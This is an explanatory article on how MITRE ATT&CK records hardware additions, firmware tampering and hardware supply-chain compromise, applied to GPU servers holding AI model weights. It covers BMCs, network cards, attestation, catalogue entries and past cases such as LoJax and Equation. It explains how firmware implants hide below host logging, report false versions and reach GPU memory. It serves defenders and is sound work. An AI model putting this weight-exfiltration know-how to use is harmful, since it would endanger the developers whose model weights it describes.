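# How MITRE ATT&amp;CK records hardware additions, firmware tampering and hardware supply-chain compromise

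## What is ATT&amp;CK, and what in a server runs beneath the operating system?

MITRE ATT&CK is a free public catalogue of what attackers do when they break into computer systems. MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains it and publishes a new version about twice a year. Security teams use it as a shared vocabulary, so an analyst can write "T1110.003" in an incident report to mean password spraying, and a reader at another company can look the number up. Many teams also use it as a checklist and mark which of the listed behaviours their tools would notice. *MITRE ATT&CK*, by Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, describes the catalogue's adoption in fields from intrusion detection to risk management, and MITRE (2026) says its users include some of the ten largest American companies.

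A small part of the catalogue covers hardware additions (devices that an attacker physically connects to a system or network), altered firmware, and hardware supply-chain compromise (tampering with equipment before the final customer receives it). Firmware is software that is stored in a hardware part and starts or runs it. These attacks matter to companies that run large AI models because their most valuable files pass through servers that contain a dozen or more small computers, each with its own firmware.

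### The parts of an entry

MITRE began the catalogue in 2013 for a research project called FMX. According to MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the project investigated whether data from endpoints, meaning the computers on a network, could help defenders find intruders already inside. At first the catalogue covered only Windows networks in large organisations. It now has three parts: Enterprise for ordinary IT systems, Mobile for phones, and ICS for industrial control systems. Servers with GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic for AI models, belong under Enterprise.

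Enterprise is organized by tactics, which are an attacker's aims, such as getting into a network or obtaining passwords. A technique is a way of achieving a tactic, and a sub-technique is a more specific form of a technique. MITRE added sub-techniques in 2020, according to its *Changelog*, so older papers sometimes use technique numbers that no longer match the current ones.

Password spraying makes a good example because its page is short and well documented. The tactic is Credential Access. The technique is Brute Force (T1110), which means guessing passwords, and Password Spraying is its third sub-technique, hence T1110.003. The attacker tries one common password against many accounts, so that no single account sees enough failures to lock. MITRE's *Brute Force* (2020) gives this description and then adds four kinds of information:

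- **Platforms** are the kinds of system on which the technique works. Password spraying has ten, among them Windows, Linux, network devices and several sorts of cloud service.
- **Procedure examples** are documented cases of a named group, campaign or piece of malware using the technique. There are 17 here. APT28, a Russian group, made about four attempts per hour on each account over days or weeks.
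- **Mitigations** are preventive measures, numbered M1036 and so on. There are three: account lockout and access rules, multi-factor authentication, and password policies.
- **A detection strategy** tells defenders how they might notice the technique. It consists of **analytics**, each describing what to look for on a particular platform. Password spraying has one strategy (DET0487) and eight analytics, one of which concerns repeated login failures on routers and switches.

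The quality of these parts varies within a single page. MITRE's lockout advice includes a useful warning that too strict a policy can lock everyone out, but the password-policy mitigation is one sentence referring the reader to guidelines from NIST, the US standards agency. Short entries are therefore not unique to hardware. The number of procedure examples differs far more from page to page. MITRE's *Phishing* (2020), on malicious email attachments, lists well over a hundred.

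Procedure examples come mainly from published incident reports and threat intelligence. MITRE also accepts some published research on new techniques when it closely resembles what attackers commonly do. An entry can therefore have few real cases behind it, and the number of examples is a quick first measure of how much real use has been publicly reported.

MITRE's general list of platforms includes Windows, macOS, Linux, network devices, containers, cloud services and phones. It has no entry for a server's firmware, a GPU, or the management computer on a server's motherboard. MITRE files firmware techniques under the operating systems that run above the firmware.

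### Size and versions

The current major version is v20, which MITRE released on 13 October 2026. The table compares its Enterprise counts with those for the April 2026 and October 2025 releases, all from MITRE's *Updates* (2025, 2026).

| Enterprise | v18 (October 2025) | v19 (April 2026) | v20 (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactics | 14 | 15 | 15 |
| Techniques | 216 | 222 | 227 |
| Sub-techniques | 475 | 475 | 479 |
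| Mitigations | 44 | 44 | 44 |
| Detection strategies | 691 | 697 | 703 |
| Analytics | 1,739 | 1,758 | 1,770 |

MITRE has since issued a point release, v20.1. Point releases correct typing and data "but not typically new content", according to MITRE's *Version History*, so the v20 counts probably still hold. Point releases are not always trivial, though, since v19.2, in August 2026, had its own release notes.

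Techniques and sub-techniques in the table total 691 in v18 and 697 in v19, the same as the number of detection strategies in each version. In v20 they total 706, against 703 strategies. Each strategy belongs to one technique or sub-technique, so nearly every entry in Enterprise now has one, including entries with hardly any documented cases. The existence of a strategy therefore doesn't show that anyone has caught an attacker with it.

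The number of mitigations has stayed at 44. MITRE reuses them across some 700 entries and writes a few lines for each pairing of mitigation and entry. The advice under a broad heading such as "password policies" can differ quite a lot between pages, so the text matters more to a defender than the heading.

The main additions in v20 cover recent attacks, including an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems, and techniques that target or use AI. MITRE's release summary lists no new Enterprise work on hardware or firmware.

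### Two recent changes

Until October 2025, detection advice was mostly a paragraph of plain text on each technique's page. Adam Pennington, who leads ATT&CK at MITRE, called the old descriptions "fairly loosey-goosey" in a webinar reported on by the security company ReversingLabs. Version 18 replaced these descriptions with detection strategies and analytics. Beard (2025), in *MITRE plans to restructure threat detection taxonomy in ATT&CK framework update*, quotes Lex Crumpton, who leads the defensive side of ATT&CK, as calling this a "complete restructuring". Kovacs (2025), in *MITRE Unveils ATT&CK v18 With Updates to Detections, Mobile, ICS*, explains that the strategy is the general approach and the analytic is the detection logic for one platform.

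The new format is much more concrete. Each analytic lists its data components, which are types of observable event such as "a process started" or "a file appeared", and the log source where each event is recorded. MITRE's *Detections, Data Sources, and STIX* describes this structure and gives as examples Sysmon, a logging tool for Windows, and auditd, its rough counterpart on Linux.

For example, in MITRE's *Detection Strategy for Spearphishing Attachment across OS Platforms* (2025), the Windows analytic links four events: a suspicious email arrives, an attachment is saved to disk, a program starts, and that program opens a network connection. The defender has to decide which file types count as risky and how close together the events must occur. These details don't show how often the rule would raise a false alarm or miss a real attack.

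Every event in that chain comes from the mail service or the operating system. That suits phishing, which takes place there, but it works less well for code that runs before the operating system or on a separate processor, because such code may leave nothing in those logs. MITRE has a data component called Firmware Modification, one of 106 in Enterprise, but someone still has to find a log that would record such a change.

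The other change came with v19 on 28 April 2026, when MITRE split the tactic Defense Evasion in two. Stealth covers attackers who hide their activity within legitimate behaviour. Defense Impairment covers attackers who interfere with the defences themselves, so that defenders, in MITRE's phrase, "can't see or trust what's happening". Firmware tampering could plausibly serve either aim, since an implant can hide below the security software or switch off the checks that would catch it.

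As of April 2026, none of the 18 techniques under Defense Impairment dealt with server firmware. The closest was Modify System Image, which concerns the operating systems of network devices such as routers. After the split, Stealth kept the old tactic's number, TA0005, as D3 Security's *MITRE ATT&CK v19 Drops April 28* points out. A detection rule that a team labelled TA0005 in 2025 therefore now appears to cover Stealth, even if its technique has moved to Defense Impairment.

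### What starts when a GPU server starts

The baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small, separate computer on a server's motherboard, with its own processor, memory, storage and, usually, network port. It runs on standby power whenever the server is plugged in, even before the server is switched on. Administrators use it to turn the server on and off remotely, monitor temperatures, view its screen output, and install new system firmware. Managing thousands of servers would be very hard without it.

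A server runs other code before it starts the operating system. In AMD's server processors, a small security processor starts before the main cores and checks the first firmware they will run. Many Intel platforms also contain a separate processor, the Management Engine. Neither processor is part of the operating system, and the server's owner normally cannot replace the code on either one.

The main cores then run the system firmware, the software that starts the computer. On current servers it follows a standard called UEFI and is stored in a flash memory chip on the motherboard. It prepares the main memory, finds the attached devices, and may run small drivers stored on expansion cards. On x86 processors, part of it stays in memory after startup, in a region that the processor stops the operating system from accessing. Arm servers have a similar protected layer.

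Next the system firmware loads a boot loader, a short program that finds and starts the operating system. The boot loader may come from a local disk, but data centres often fetch it over the network, in which case the network card is already running. Finally the operating system, nearly always Linux on a GPU server, loads its drivers and starts logging. Security software also starts at this stage, after all the code described so far has run.

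GPUs and network cards run their own firmware when they start. Software that runs one part of a computer like this is called component firmware. When a GPU receives power, it runs firmware from a chip on its own board. On recent Nvidia GPUs, the Linux driver later passes a signed firmware file to a management processor inside the GPU, which takes over much of the work of running the GPU. Servers with eight GPUs usually also contain chips that connect the GPUs to one another, and these have firmware too.

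A simple network card has a controller and some firmware. A data processing unit (DPU) is a programmable network card with its own general-purpose processor, and it often runs a complete Linux system separate from the host's operating system. Cloud companies use DPUs partly because this separation lets them keep control of networking and storage on the card, out of reach of a customer who controls the server's operating system.

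| Part | When its code starts | What the host's operating system can learn about that code |
|---|---|---|
| BMC | On standby power, before the server is on | The version and settings that the BMC reports |
| Security processor | Before or alongside the main cores | Version and status |
| System firmware | At power-on | Often the contents of the flash chip, but not the protected part in memory |
| Boot loader | After the system firmware | The file on disk, which may differ from the copy that ran |
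| Operating system | After the boot loader | Its own files, programs and logs |
| GPU | At power-on, and again when the driver loads | The file the driver passes over and the version the GPU reports, but not the management processor's working memory |
| Network card or DPU | At power-on | The version and settings that the card reports |

So the operating system cannot directly inspect the code running on the BMC, the security processor, the GPU's management processor or the network card, or the protected part of the system firmware. It can query most of them for a version number, but the firmware being checked supplies the answer, and altered firmware can return the expected number. Reading the flash chip is not conclusive either, since code that started earlier may be able to interfere with the reading.

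Cards in a server can usually read and write parts of the main memory without involving the main processor, which lets them move data quickly. A component called the IOMMU restricts each card to the memory that the operating system has assigned to it, if it is switched on and configured properly. Otherwise, a compromised card may have much more access to the operating system than the operating system has to the card.

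### How a server can check itself

Four terms recur in the advice on this problem.

A **root of trust** is the component that everyone assumes is correct and that starts the checking of everything else. It is often a small dedicated chip, or code that the manufacturer permanently built into a processor. If it is wrong, the checks that depend on it are of little use.

**Secure Boot** blocks unsigned code from starting. On an ordinary server, the system firmware checks the digital signature on the boot loader before running it.

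**Measured boot** means recording a fingerprint of each piece of code as it starts, usually in a security chip called a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). Measured boot alone doesn't stop tampered code from running, but the code's fingerprint will differ from the expected one.

In **attestation**, a device signs a report of the firmware and settings it is running, and another machine checks the report. A company might give a server its decryption keys only if the report matches an approved list. Someone has to write that list and revise it with every firmware update.

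### Where the model weights are

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and whoever copies them has the model. RAND, an American research organisation, grades their protection on a scale from SL1, which is likely to stop amateurs, to SL5, meant to withstand the most capable states. At one byte per number, a model with a trillion weights takes up a terabyte. Eight Nvidia H200 GPUs, with 141 gigabytes of memory each, could just about hold it, so developers spread large models over many GPUs and often over several servers. The weights are normally encrypted in storage. When a model starts, they arrive through a network card or from a local disk, usually pass through the server's main memory, and are loaded into GPU memory, where they stay while the model serves users. The GPUs need them in usable form, so encryption in storage no longer protects them. Many AI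 clusters also let network cards read and write GPU memory directly, which speeds up data exchange between GPUs in different servers. On such a server, the network card can have a path to the weights that bypasses the main processor and the operating system's logs.

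## What do ATT&CK's hardware and firmware entries say?

ATT&CK's Enterprise matrix has eight entries that could apply to a tampered network card or the server around it. Compromise Hardware Supply Chain (T1195.003) and Hardware Additions (T1200) concern physical equipment. The other six are Pre-OS Boot (T1542), which covers code that runs before the operating system, and its five sub-techniques. Most of the descriptions are one or two paragraphs long.

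The entries differ mainly in when and how the attacker makes the change. Tampering before the customer receives a product falls under T1195.003, and a device that someone connects later falls under T1200. Rewriting the firmware or startup code of a machine the attacker already controls falls under T1542 or one of its sub-techniques.

MITRE last edited most of these entries between October 2025 and May 2026. MITRE's *August 2026 Enterprise Updates* (2026) lists corrections to six techniques, none of them about hardware or firmware. MITRE's v20 summary doesn't mention the eight entries, so their wording and counts very probably still hold.

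### Tampering before delivery

MITRE's *Supply Chain Compromise* (2020) describes hardware supply-chain compromise in three sentences. Attackers may "manipulate hardware components in products prior to receipt by a final consumer". This may put a backdoor in a server, workstation, network device or peripheral that is hard to detect and gives them a high degree of control. The technique covers changes to firmware as well as physical parts, so it includes both a network card with an extra chip and one with rewritten firmware, if someone altered them before delivery.

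Those sentences don't explain how an attacker would get at the equipment. MITRE's *Supply Chain Compromise* (2018), the entry for the parent technique (T1195), is a little more specific. It lists nine points at which attackers can interfere. Most concern software, but the list also includes shipment interdiction (intercepting goods on their way to the buyer) and the sale of modified or counterfeit products to legitimate distributors.

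The parent technique's five procedure examples all involve software or service providers. Two are malware families that spread through pirated programs. MITRE says on the same page that attackers have "often focused on malicious additions to legitimate software". MITRE created the hardware sub-technique in March 2020, but the August 2026 copy of its page listed no procedure examples.

The hardware supply-chain entry lists one mitigation, Boot Integrity (M1046). MITRE recommends a Trusted Platform Module, a secure or trusted boot process, and a check on whether the existing system firmware is vulnerable to modification. These measures concern the code that starts the computer. The entry lists no mitigation for choosing suppliers, sealing shipments or examining equipment on arrival.

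Until October 2025, the detection advice was two sentences long, and the first recommended physically inspecting hardware for signs of tampering. The replacement, DET0368, has three analytics, one each for Windows, Linux and macOS. They look for events such as an unexpected change of firmware version, a failed signature check, a difference in the hardware inventory or a failed attestation, followed by unfamiliar programs or drivers. These analytics are more precise than the old advice, but they all depend on what the running computer reports, and the page no longer mentions physical inspection.

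### Devices that an attacker connects

MITRE's *Hardware Additions* (2018) covers computer accessories, networking hardware and other computing devices that attackers physically introduce to gain access. The device has to add a capability, so a USB stick that only carries malware belongs to another technique, Replication Through Removable Media.

MITRE names five things a device might do. It might copy network traffic, alter that traffic, send keystrokes as a keyboard would, add a wireless access point to the network, or read the operating system's memory through direct memory access, which ordinary cards use to move data. The four works MITRE cites for these capabilities date from 2011 to 2016.

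MITRE acknowledges in this entry that public references to attackers using such devices "are scarce", though many penetration testers (people whom organisations hire to attack them) use them. *T1200 Hardware Additions Mappings*, from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research group linked to MITRE, reproduces the earlier v9 text, which contains nearly the same sentence. Hardware Additions is therefore in the catalogue largely because of what testers do and what the tools can do.

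The single procedure example is DarkVishnya, a group that used cheap laptops, Raspberry Pi mini-computers and a USB attack tool on organisations' premises to reach their local networks. These were all separate devices on the network rather than components inside a server.

Even so, a card inside a server seems to fit the entry. MITRE's description includes "networking hardware", and the entry's detection strategy, DET0069, mentions PCIe, the type of connection that GPUs and network cards use. The rest of the guidance mostly covers devices that someone plugs in from outside. One mitigation restricts which devices may join the network, for example by requiring certificates, and the other uses security software on the computer to block unknown accessories. All three analytics start with the operating system detecting a new device.

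MITRE has deprecated an older entry, *Unauthorized user introduces compromise delivery mechanism*, and the entry's page now only refers readers to Hardware Additions "where appropriate". The entry came from PRE-ATT&CK, a separate catalogue of attackers' preparations that MITRE retired in October 2020.

### Firmware and startup code changed after a break-in

MITRE's *Pre-OS Boot* (2019) belongs to two tactics: Persistence, which means keeping access through restarts and clean-ups, and Stealth. Neither is about getting in. An attacker who uses Pre-OS Boot normally has powerful access already, and an older version of the Bootkit sub-technique, which the security company Y-Security reproduces in Y-Security's *T1542.003 Bootkit* (2019), gave administrator or SYSTEM rights as a requirement. (SYSTEM is the most privileged account on Windows.)

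MITRE warns that malware at this level "will not be detected by host software-based defenses". The parent entry has no procedure examples. It lists five mitigations, most of them general: audits, boot integrity, restricted network access, careful handling of privileged accounts, and updates. The sub-techniques differ mainly in where the altered code is stored.

**System Firmware (T1542.001)** is the code on the motherboard's flash chip. MITRE gives three procedure examples, all malware that changed the BIOS or its successor UEFI: a rootkit that the Italian company Hacking Team developed, LoJax, and Trojan.Mebromi. MITRE lists the platforms as Windows and network devices.

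**Component Firmware (T1542.002)** covers the firmware of other parts. An altered network card or GPU fits most naturally here, although MITRE names neither. MITRE notes that such parts may lack the integrity checks that protect system firmware, and that altered component firmware can survive wiping and reinstalling a disk. The two examples are Cyclops Blink, which altered firmware on devices including WatchGuard firewalls, and the group MITRE calls Equation, which could overwrite the firmware of some hard drives. The only mitigation is one sentence recommending regular firmware updates.

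**Bootkit (T1542.003)** concerns startup code on a disk. On older computers this code is in the first sectors of the drive, and on UEFI computers it is in files in the EFI system partition, a small area that holds boot loaders. MITRE gives nine procedure examples, more than for any other entry in the set. They include APT28 and the North Korean Lazarus Group. Replacing the disk should remove a pure bootkit but would leave altered firmware on the motherboard.

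**ROMMONkit (T1542.004)** is specific to Cisco. It is named after ROM Monitor, the firmware that starts many Cisco routers and switches. An attacker with enough access can replace that firmware with a modified version. MITRE lists no procedure examples for this technique.

**TFTP Boot (T1542.005)** also has none. Some network devices can load their operating system from a central server over TFTP, a simple file-transfer protocol, and an attacker may redirect them to a malicious server. GPU servers often start over the network too, but MITRE limits this entry to the operating systems of network devices. An attack that made a GPU server load a malicious boot loader over the network would probably have to go under the parent technique, Pre-OS Boot.

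The examples don't always follow these divisions. TrickBot appears under Bootkit because it can implant malicious code in a device's firmware, but MITRE's definitions would make that System Firmware or Component Firmware. Cyclops Blink, which attacked firewalls, is listed under Component Firmware, whose platforms don't include network devices. System Firmware's platforms do include them, but all of its examples are PC malware. These errors are small, and they matter mainly because the entries have so few examples that moving one changes the overall impression of an entry.

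### Neighbouring entries

Firmware Corruption (T1495), listed under the tactic Impact (damage or disruption), covers attackers who erase or damage firmware so that a device stops working. MITRE's *Firmware Corruption* (2019) mentions motherboards, hard drives and video cards, and is the only one of these Enterprise entries to mention GPUs in any form. Someone trying to steal model weights would want the GPU to keep working, so the entry has little bearing on theft.

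It has two procedure examples. One is TrickBot again, because one of its modules can write or erase system firmware. The other is the ransomware Bad Rabbit, which installs a modified boot loader that prevents a normal start. A boot loader isn't firmware, so this example would fit better under Bootkit.

Modify System Image (T1601) covers changes to the operating systems of routers and similar equipment, where one file often contains nearly the whole system. MITRE's *Modify System Image* (2020) has one procedure example, malware that altered the login code of Ivanti VPN devices. Of its two sub-techniques, Patch System Image also has one example and Downgrade System Image has none.

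MITRE's description of Patch System Image is the most detailed text in this part of the catalogue. MITRE says an attacker can change the operating system in storage or only in memory. A change in memory disappears at the next restart unless the attacker has also altered the boot loader, for which MITRE refers to ROMMONkit. MITRE also says a patched system can display a false version number, so that a downgraded device appears up to date. A server's BMC or network card could also report a false version, but none of the server entries mentions this.

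ATT&CK has a separate hardware supply-chain entry for phones (T1474.002). MITRE's *Supply Chain Compromise* (2022) repeats the Enterprise description almost word for word, without the list of devices. It has no procedure examples, and its one mitigation is to install security updates, which may improve the checks that detect altered hardware. Its two analytics rely on app permissions, app status and network traffic.

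ATT&CK covers industrial control systems (ICS) much more fully. MITRE added sub-techniques to ICS with v19, and one of them, also named System Firmware (T1693.001), covers malicious or outdated firmware on equipment such as controllers, gateways and switches. MITRE's *Modify Firmware* (2026), updated for v20, has four procedure examples. In the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid, the Russian group Sandworm disabled gateways by overwriting their firmware. During attacks in Poland in 2025, corrupted firmware made power-grid equipment restart in a loop.

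The 13 mitigations for this ICS entry include comparing new firmware with a trusted fingerprint before installing it and accepting only firmware that the vendor has signed. Component Firmware, the closest Enterprise counterpart for cards and disks, lists neither. This is partly because the ICS entry is broader. It covers both tampering that disables equipment and tampering that hides in it, which Enterprise treats separately, and its ten types of target range from safety controllers to VPN servers. But both measures would be just as relevant to a server's network card.

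### The entries side by side

The sub-techniques of Pre-OS Boot appear with their parent's tactics. Password Spraying, the example from the introduction to the catalogue, is there for scale.

| Entry | Tactic | Platforms | Created | Procedure examples | Mitigations | Detection strategy (analytics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compromise Hardware Supply Chain (T1195.003) | Initial Access | Linux, macOS, Windows | March 2020 | 0 | 1 | DET0368 (3) |
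| Hardware Additions (T1200) | Initial Access | Linux, macOS, Windows | April 2018 | 1 | 2 | DET0069 (3) |
| Pre-OS Boot (T1542) | Persistence, Stealth | Linux, macOS, Windows, network devices | November 2019 | 0 | 5 | DET0278 (4) |
| System Firmware (T1542.001) | Persistence, Stealth | Windows, network devices | December 2019 | 3 | 3 | DET0099 (2) |
| Component Firmware (T1542.002) | Persistence, Stealth | Linux, macOS, Windows | December 2019 | 2 | 1 | DET0323 (3) |
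| Bootkit (T1542.003) | Persistence, Stealth | Linux, Windows | December 2019 | 9 | 2 | DET0150 (2) |
| ROMMONkit (T1542.004) | Persistence, Stealth | Network devices | October 2020 | 0 | 3 | DET0175 (1) |
| TFTP Boot (T1542.005) | Persistence, Stealth | Network devices | October 2020 | 0 | 6 | DET0582 (1) |
| Firmware Corruption (T1495) | Impact | Linux, macOS, Windows, network devices | April 2019 | 2 | 3 | DET0167 (4) |
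| Modify System Image (T1601) | Defense Impairment | Network devices | October 2020 | 1 | 6 | DET0170 (1) |
| Mobile: Compromise Hardware Supply Chain (T1474.002) | Initial Access | Android, iOS | March 2022 | 0 | 1 | DET0604 (2) |
| ICS: System Firmware (T1693.001) | From the separate ICS list | Embedded, Linux, Windows, network devices | April 2026 | 4 | 13 | DET0731 (4) |
| For scale: Password Spraying (T1110.003) | Credential Access | Ten platforms | 2020 | 17 | 3 | DET0487 (8) |

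The eight core entries have 15 procedure examples in total, compared with 17 for Password Spraying and well over a hundred for Spearphishing Attachment. Nine of the 15 are under Bootkit, leaving six for connected devices and firmware proper, even though Enterprise v20 tracked 842 pieces of software and 178 groups. None of the 15 describes an altered GPU, network card or BMC.

The number of mitigations an entry lists has little to do with its number of examples. TFTP Boot has no examples but six mitigations, probably because much of the general advice on managing routers applies to it. Component Firmware has two examples and one mitigation. Component Firmware and Compromise Hardware Supply Chain, the two entries that best describe a tampered GPU or network card, have the shortest lists of mitigations in the Enterprise part of the table.

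MITRE added all eight core entries between April 2018 and October 2020 and has changed their descriptions little since. The ICS entry, the most recent in the table, has the most procedure examples apart from Bootkit and Password Spraying.

### Why System Firmware leaves out Linux

GPU servers nearly always run Linux, but System Firmware lists only Windows and network devices as platforms. Its parent, Pre-OS Boot, does include Linux. MITRE last edited both entries on 12 May 2026, after the v19 release, and left this difference in place.

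Leaving out Linux makes little technical sense, because the flash chip on a motherboard is the same whether the server runs Windows or Linux. MITRE gives no reason for the omission. It may have listed platforms based on reported cases, since all three examples targeted Windows computers, but that wouldn't explain why it includes network devices without an example.

Because of this gap, a team that filters ATT&CK for Linux techniques would see Pre-OS Boot, Component Firmware and Bootkit, but not the entry for the motherboard's own firmware. A coverage chart made from that list could then look complete even though it omits this entry.

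Some relevant advice for Linux is spread across three other entries. The Linux analytic for Compromise Hardware Supply Chain looks for unexpected changes in the UEFI or BIOS version. MITRE's *Firmware Modification via Flash Tool or Corrupted Firmware Upload* (2025), the detection strategy for Firmware Corruption, has a Linux analytic for programs that rewrite firmware, though that entry is about sabotage. The Linux analytic under Pre-OS Boot covers boot loaders and startup files on the disk.

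The ICS version of System Firmware does list Linux as a platform, but its Linux analytic monitors an engineer's workstation that sends firmware to other equipment. It doesn't cover a Linux server whose own firmware has changed.

### One altered network card, three entries

Suppose a company checks the network cards in its GPU servers and finds one whose firmware doesn't match the manufacturer's published fingerprint. Assume the mismatch isn't an innocent error, such as a missing entry on the list of approved versions. The card could have ended up in the server in at least three ways.

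| What happened | Entry | What the tactic suggests | Mitigations for that entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone altered the card at the factory, at a distributor or in transit | Compromise Hardware Supply Chain (T1195.003) | The card was the attacker's way in | Boot Integrity |
| Someone with access to the data centre installed an altered card | Hardware Additions (T1200) | The card was the attacker's way in | Control of which devices may join the network; blocking of unknown devices |
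| Someone with control of the server rewrote the firmware of its genuine card | Component Firmware (T1542.002) | The attacker was already inside | Firmware updates |

The card could contain identical code in all three cases. Examining it would then show what the code does, and perhaps who wrote it, but not which entry applies, because that depends on when and how the change happened.

If the company took a fingerprint of the firmware when the card arrived, and it matched the expected one, the change probably came later. A serial number that differs from the purchase record suggests that someone swapped the card. Finding the same alteration on unopened spares from the same shipment would be strong evidence of tampering before delivery. Logs might also show a firmware update that nobody at the company had planned.

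The fingerprint taken on arrival is weak evidence if the card's own firmware supplied it, and an attacker with administrator rights could have deleted the logs. Many companies won't have recorded the firmware on every card they received, so the defender may have to leave the question open.

The choice of entry affects what the company does next. If it records the card as Component Firmware, it will look for an earlier break-in and stolen administrator passwords. If it chooses Compromise Hardware Supply Chain, the urgent task is to check every other card from the same source. If it chooses Hardware Additions, the urgent task is to find out who entered the data centre. A company that settles on one explanation too early could miss a second altered card or an attacker who is still on the network.

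ATT&CK allows several techniques to apply to one incident. On a literal reading of the entries, a card that someone altered in transit could count as both Compromise Hardware Supply Chain and Component Firmware, since the attacker changed a component's firmware and the change persists. An analyst could therefore record Component Firmware for what the company found and mark how it arrived as unknown. MITRE doesn't explain how to handle this case, and Enterprise has no entry for an altered component of unknown origin.

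The Center for Threat-Informed Defense links categories from a vocabulary for recording security incidents to ATT&CK techniques. Its mapping for v19.1 relates "Hardware tampering or physical alteration" to Hardware Additions. By MITRE's definitions, however, tampering with a product before delivery belongs under Compromise Hardware Supply Chain. Two analysts could therefore describe the same altered card correctly, each in their own vocabulary, and arrive at different ATT&CK numbers.

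Some cases are hard to classify even when the facts are clear, because MITRE doesn't define "final consumer". A company might send a faulty card away for repair and receive it back with altered firmware. The tampering then happened after the first delivery but before the second. Compromise Hardware Supply Chain still seems the best fit, but the wording is ambiguous.

Rented servers raise a similar problem. An AI developer that rents GPU servers from a cloud company never takes delivery of the hardware. If someone alters a network card after the cloud company receives it but before the developer starts using the server, the cloud company would treat this as tampering in its own data centre, under Hardware Additions or Component Firmware, while the developer would see a server that was compromised before it started using it.

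## Why does ATT&CK record so few real cases?

The original reports on four of the six procedure examples that concern connected devices or altered firmware help to explain why there aren't more, because they show how investigators learned of the cases. The four are the DarkVishnya bank thefts, the LoJax malware, the Hacking Team rootkit and the Equation group's hard-drive firmware.

### Four cases and how they came to light

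In 2017 and 2018 thieves stole an estimated tens of millions of dollars from at least eight banks in Eastern Europe. Kaspersky, the Russian security company that investigated the thefts, describes them in *DarkVishnya*. In each case someone entered a bank building, posing for instance as a courier or job seeker, and connected a small device to the local network. MITRE lists the devices as laptops, mini-computers or USB tools. Each had a mobile modem, so the attackers could reach it from outside and look for the computers that handled payments.

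Kaspersky's staff worked out what had happened after the money was gone. The device appeared on the network as an unknown computer, a flash drive or a keyboard, which made the entry point hard to find. Kaspersky's evidence is first-hand, although it named none of the banks. Stolen money gives the victim a reason to investigate, but a company whose model weights were copied still has them and may never investigate.

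LoJax is the best-documented firmware case of the four. It began as LoJack, a legitimate anti-theft program for laptops. LoJack has a system firmware component that reinstalls the program after a disk replacement, so a stolen laptop can still report its location. By early 2017, attackers were using an altered copy that contacted their own servers. The security company Arbor Networks described the altered copies in May 2018, but nobody but the attackers knew how they had reached the victims' computers.

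The Slovak antivirus company ESET reports in *LoJax* (2018) that it found, next to some of those copies, tools for reading a computer's system firmware and one that could add a malicious module and write the result back to the flash chip. The module reinstalled the altered program when the computer started, even after Windows was reinstalled or the disk was replaced. ESET then searched the data from its firmware scanner, a new feature of its products, and found the same module on at least one computer.

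ESET attributed LoJax with high confidence to the group it calls Sednit, which MITRE calls APT28. Most of the affected systems also had other Sednit tools on them, and some of the control servers had been used in earlier Sednit operations. ESET could only guess how the firmware tools had arrived, and thought that most copies of the altered program had been installed without the firmware module. So there is good evidence for the tools, the module and one infected machine, but very little about how often Sednit used them.

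The evidence for the third case is weaker. Hacking Team sold surveillance software to governments, and on 5 July 2015 intruders released more than 400 gigabytes of its confidential files. Trend Micro's *Hacking Team Uses UEFI BIOS Rootkit to Keep RCS 9 Agent* (2015) describes a firmware rootkit among them, which checked at every start whether the company's spying program was still on the computer and restored it if it was missing. Hacking Team had written a help tool for its customers and offered support when a computer's firmware was incompatible, so it evidently meant the rootkit for real use.

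Trend Micro did not know whom Hacking Team's UEFI rootkit had affected. Three years later, ESET wrote that nobody had published a report of a real victim, either of this rootkit or of a similar Mac implant in the leaked Vault 7 files. MITRE's *Hacking Team UEFI Rootkit* (2017) nevertheless describes it as keeping spying software "on some targeted systems". MITRE probably took this from Trend Micro, which wrote that Hacking Team used the rootkit on its targets' systems. That is a fair inference because the product had paying customers, but one of the three examples ATT&amp;CK lists under System Firmware depends on it.

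The Equation group is Kaspersky's name for an espionage group that has been active since at least 2001. Kaspersky's *Equation Group* (2015) describes two modules that could rewrite the firmware of hard drives. The earlier module supported six categories of drive and the later one supported 12, from makers including Seagate, Western Digital, Samsung and Toshiba. The altered firmware survived disk formatting and reinstallation of the operating system, and gave the attackers a hidden storage area on the disk.

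Kaspersky found the group by luck while studying Regin, a different espionage program, on a computer in the Middle East. So many groups had infected the computer that Kaspersky's researchers called it "The Magnet of Threats". One module on it matched neither Regin nor the other malware there. If the dates in the files are genuine, the older firmware module was more than four years old when Kaspersky published its report. Kaspersky identified only a few victims of the firmware modules and did not say which country was responsible. A leaked catalogue of tools from the US National Security Agency (NSA) describes one called IRATEMONK that also hid in hard-drive firmware.

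Of the four, only LoJax was found by a product that scans for altered firmware, and ESET knew what to search for because it already had the attackers' tools.

### Cases that the entries leave out

The best-known account of tampering in transit comes from the documents that Edward Snowden took from the NSA. In May 2014 the journalist Glenn Greenwald published an item from an internal NSA newsletter, dated June 2010. According to the item, NSA staff intercepted servers, routers and other network equipment being shipped to targets, installed implants, repacked the equipment and sent it on. Accompanying photographs show people opening a Cisco box. The author counts these operations among the most productive of the unit that ran them.

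An internal newsletter is strong evidence that the practice existed, since its author was writing for colleagues. It is less useful to a defender because no outside investigator has published an examination of an intercepted router, so there is no public description of what an altered one looks like. MITRE lists "shipment interdiction" as a form of supply-chain compromise, and the NSA's practice closely matches the definition of Compromise Hardware Supply Chain, but the entry doesn't mention it.

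Kaspersky found signs of interception without relying on a leak. Some participants in a scientific conference in Houston later received by post a CD-ROM of the proceedings that infected their computers with Equation malware. Kaspersky did not think the organisers were responsible and could not say how the attackers had got access to the discs. It also found an altered installation disc for Oracle software. These cases would not belong under the hardware entry because they involve malicious software on a disc, but they show that at least one group was willing to tamper with goods in the post.

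ATT&CK also omits some firmware malware that has been public for years. The three examples under System Firmware do not include MosaicRegressor, which Kaspersky described in 2020. Kaspersky's researchers found several suspicious firmware images with components taken, with minor changes, from Hacking Team's leaked code. ESET had already traced part of LoJax to the same leak. The eight entries also leave out iLOBleed, malware that altered the BMC firmware of Hewlett Packard Enterprise servers.

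ATT&CK's ROMMONkit entry currently has no examples, but a case from September 2025 closely matches MITRE's definition. Cisco reported that attackers who had broken into some of its older firewalls had, in some cases, changed ROM Monitor, the startup firmware, so that their access survived restarts and software upgrades. The affected models lacked the hardware-backed startup checks of newer ones. Cisco had learned of the attacks while helping government agencies respond to incidents, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published an analysis of the malware.

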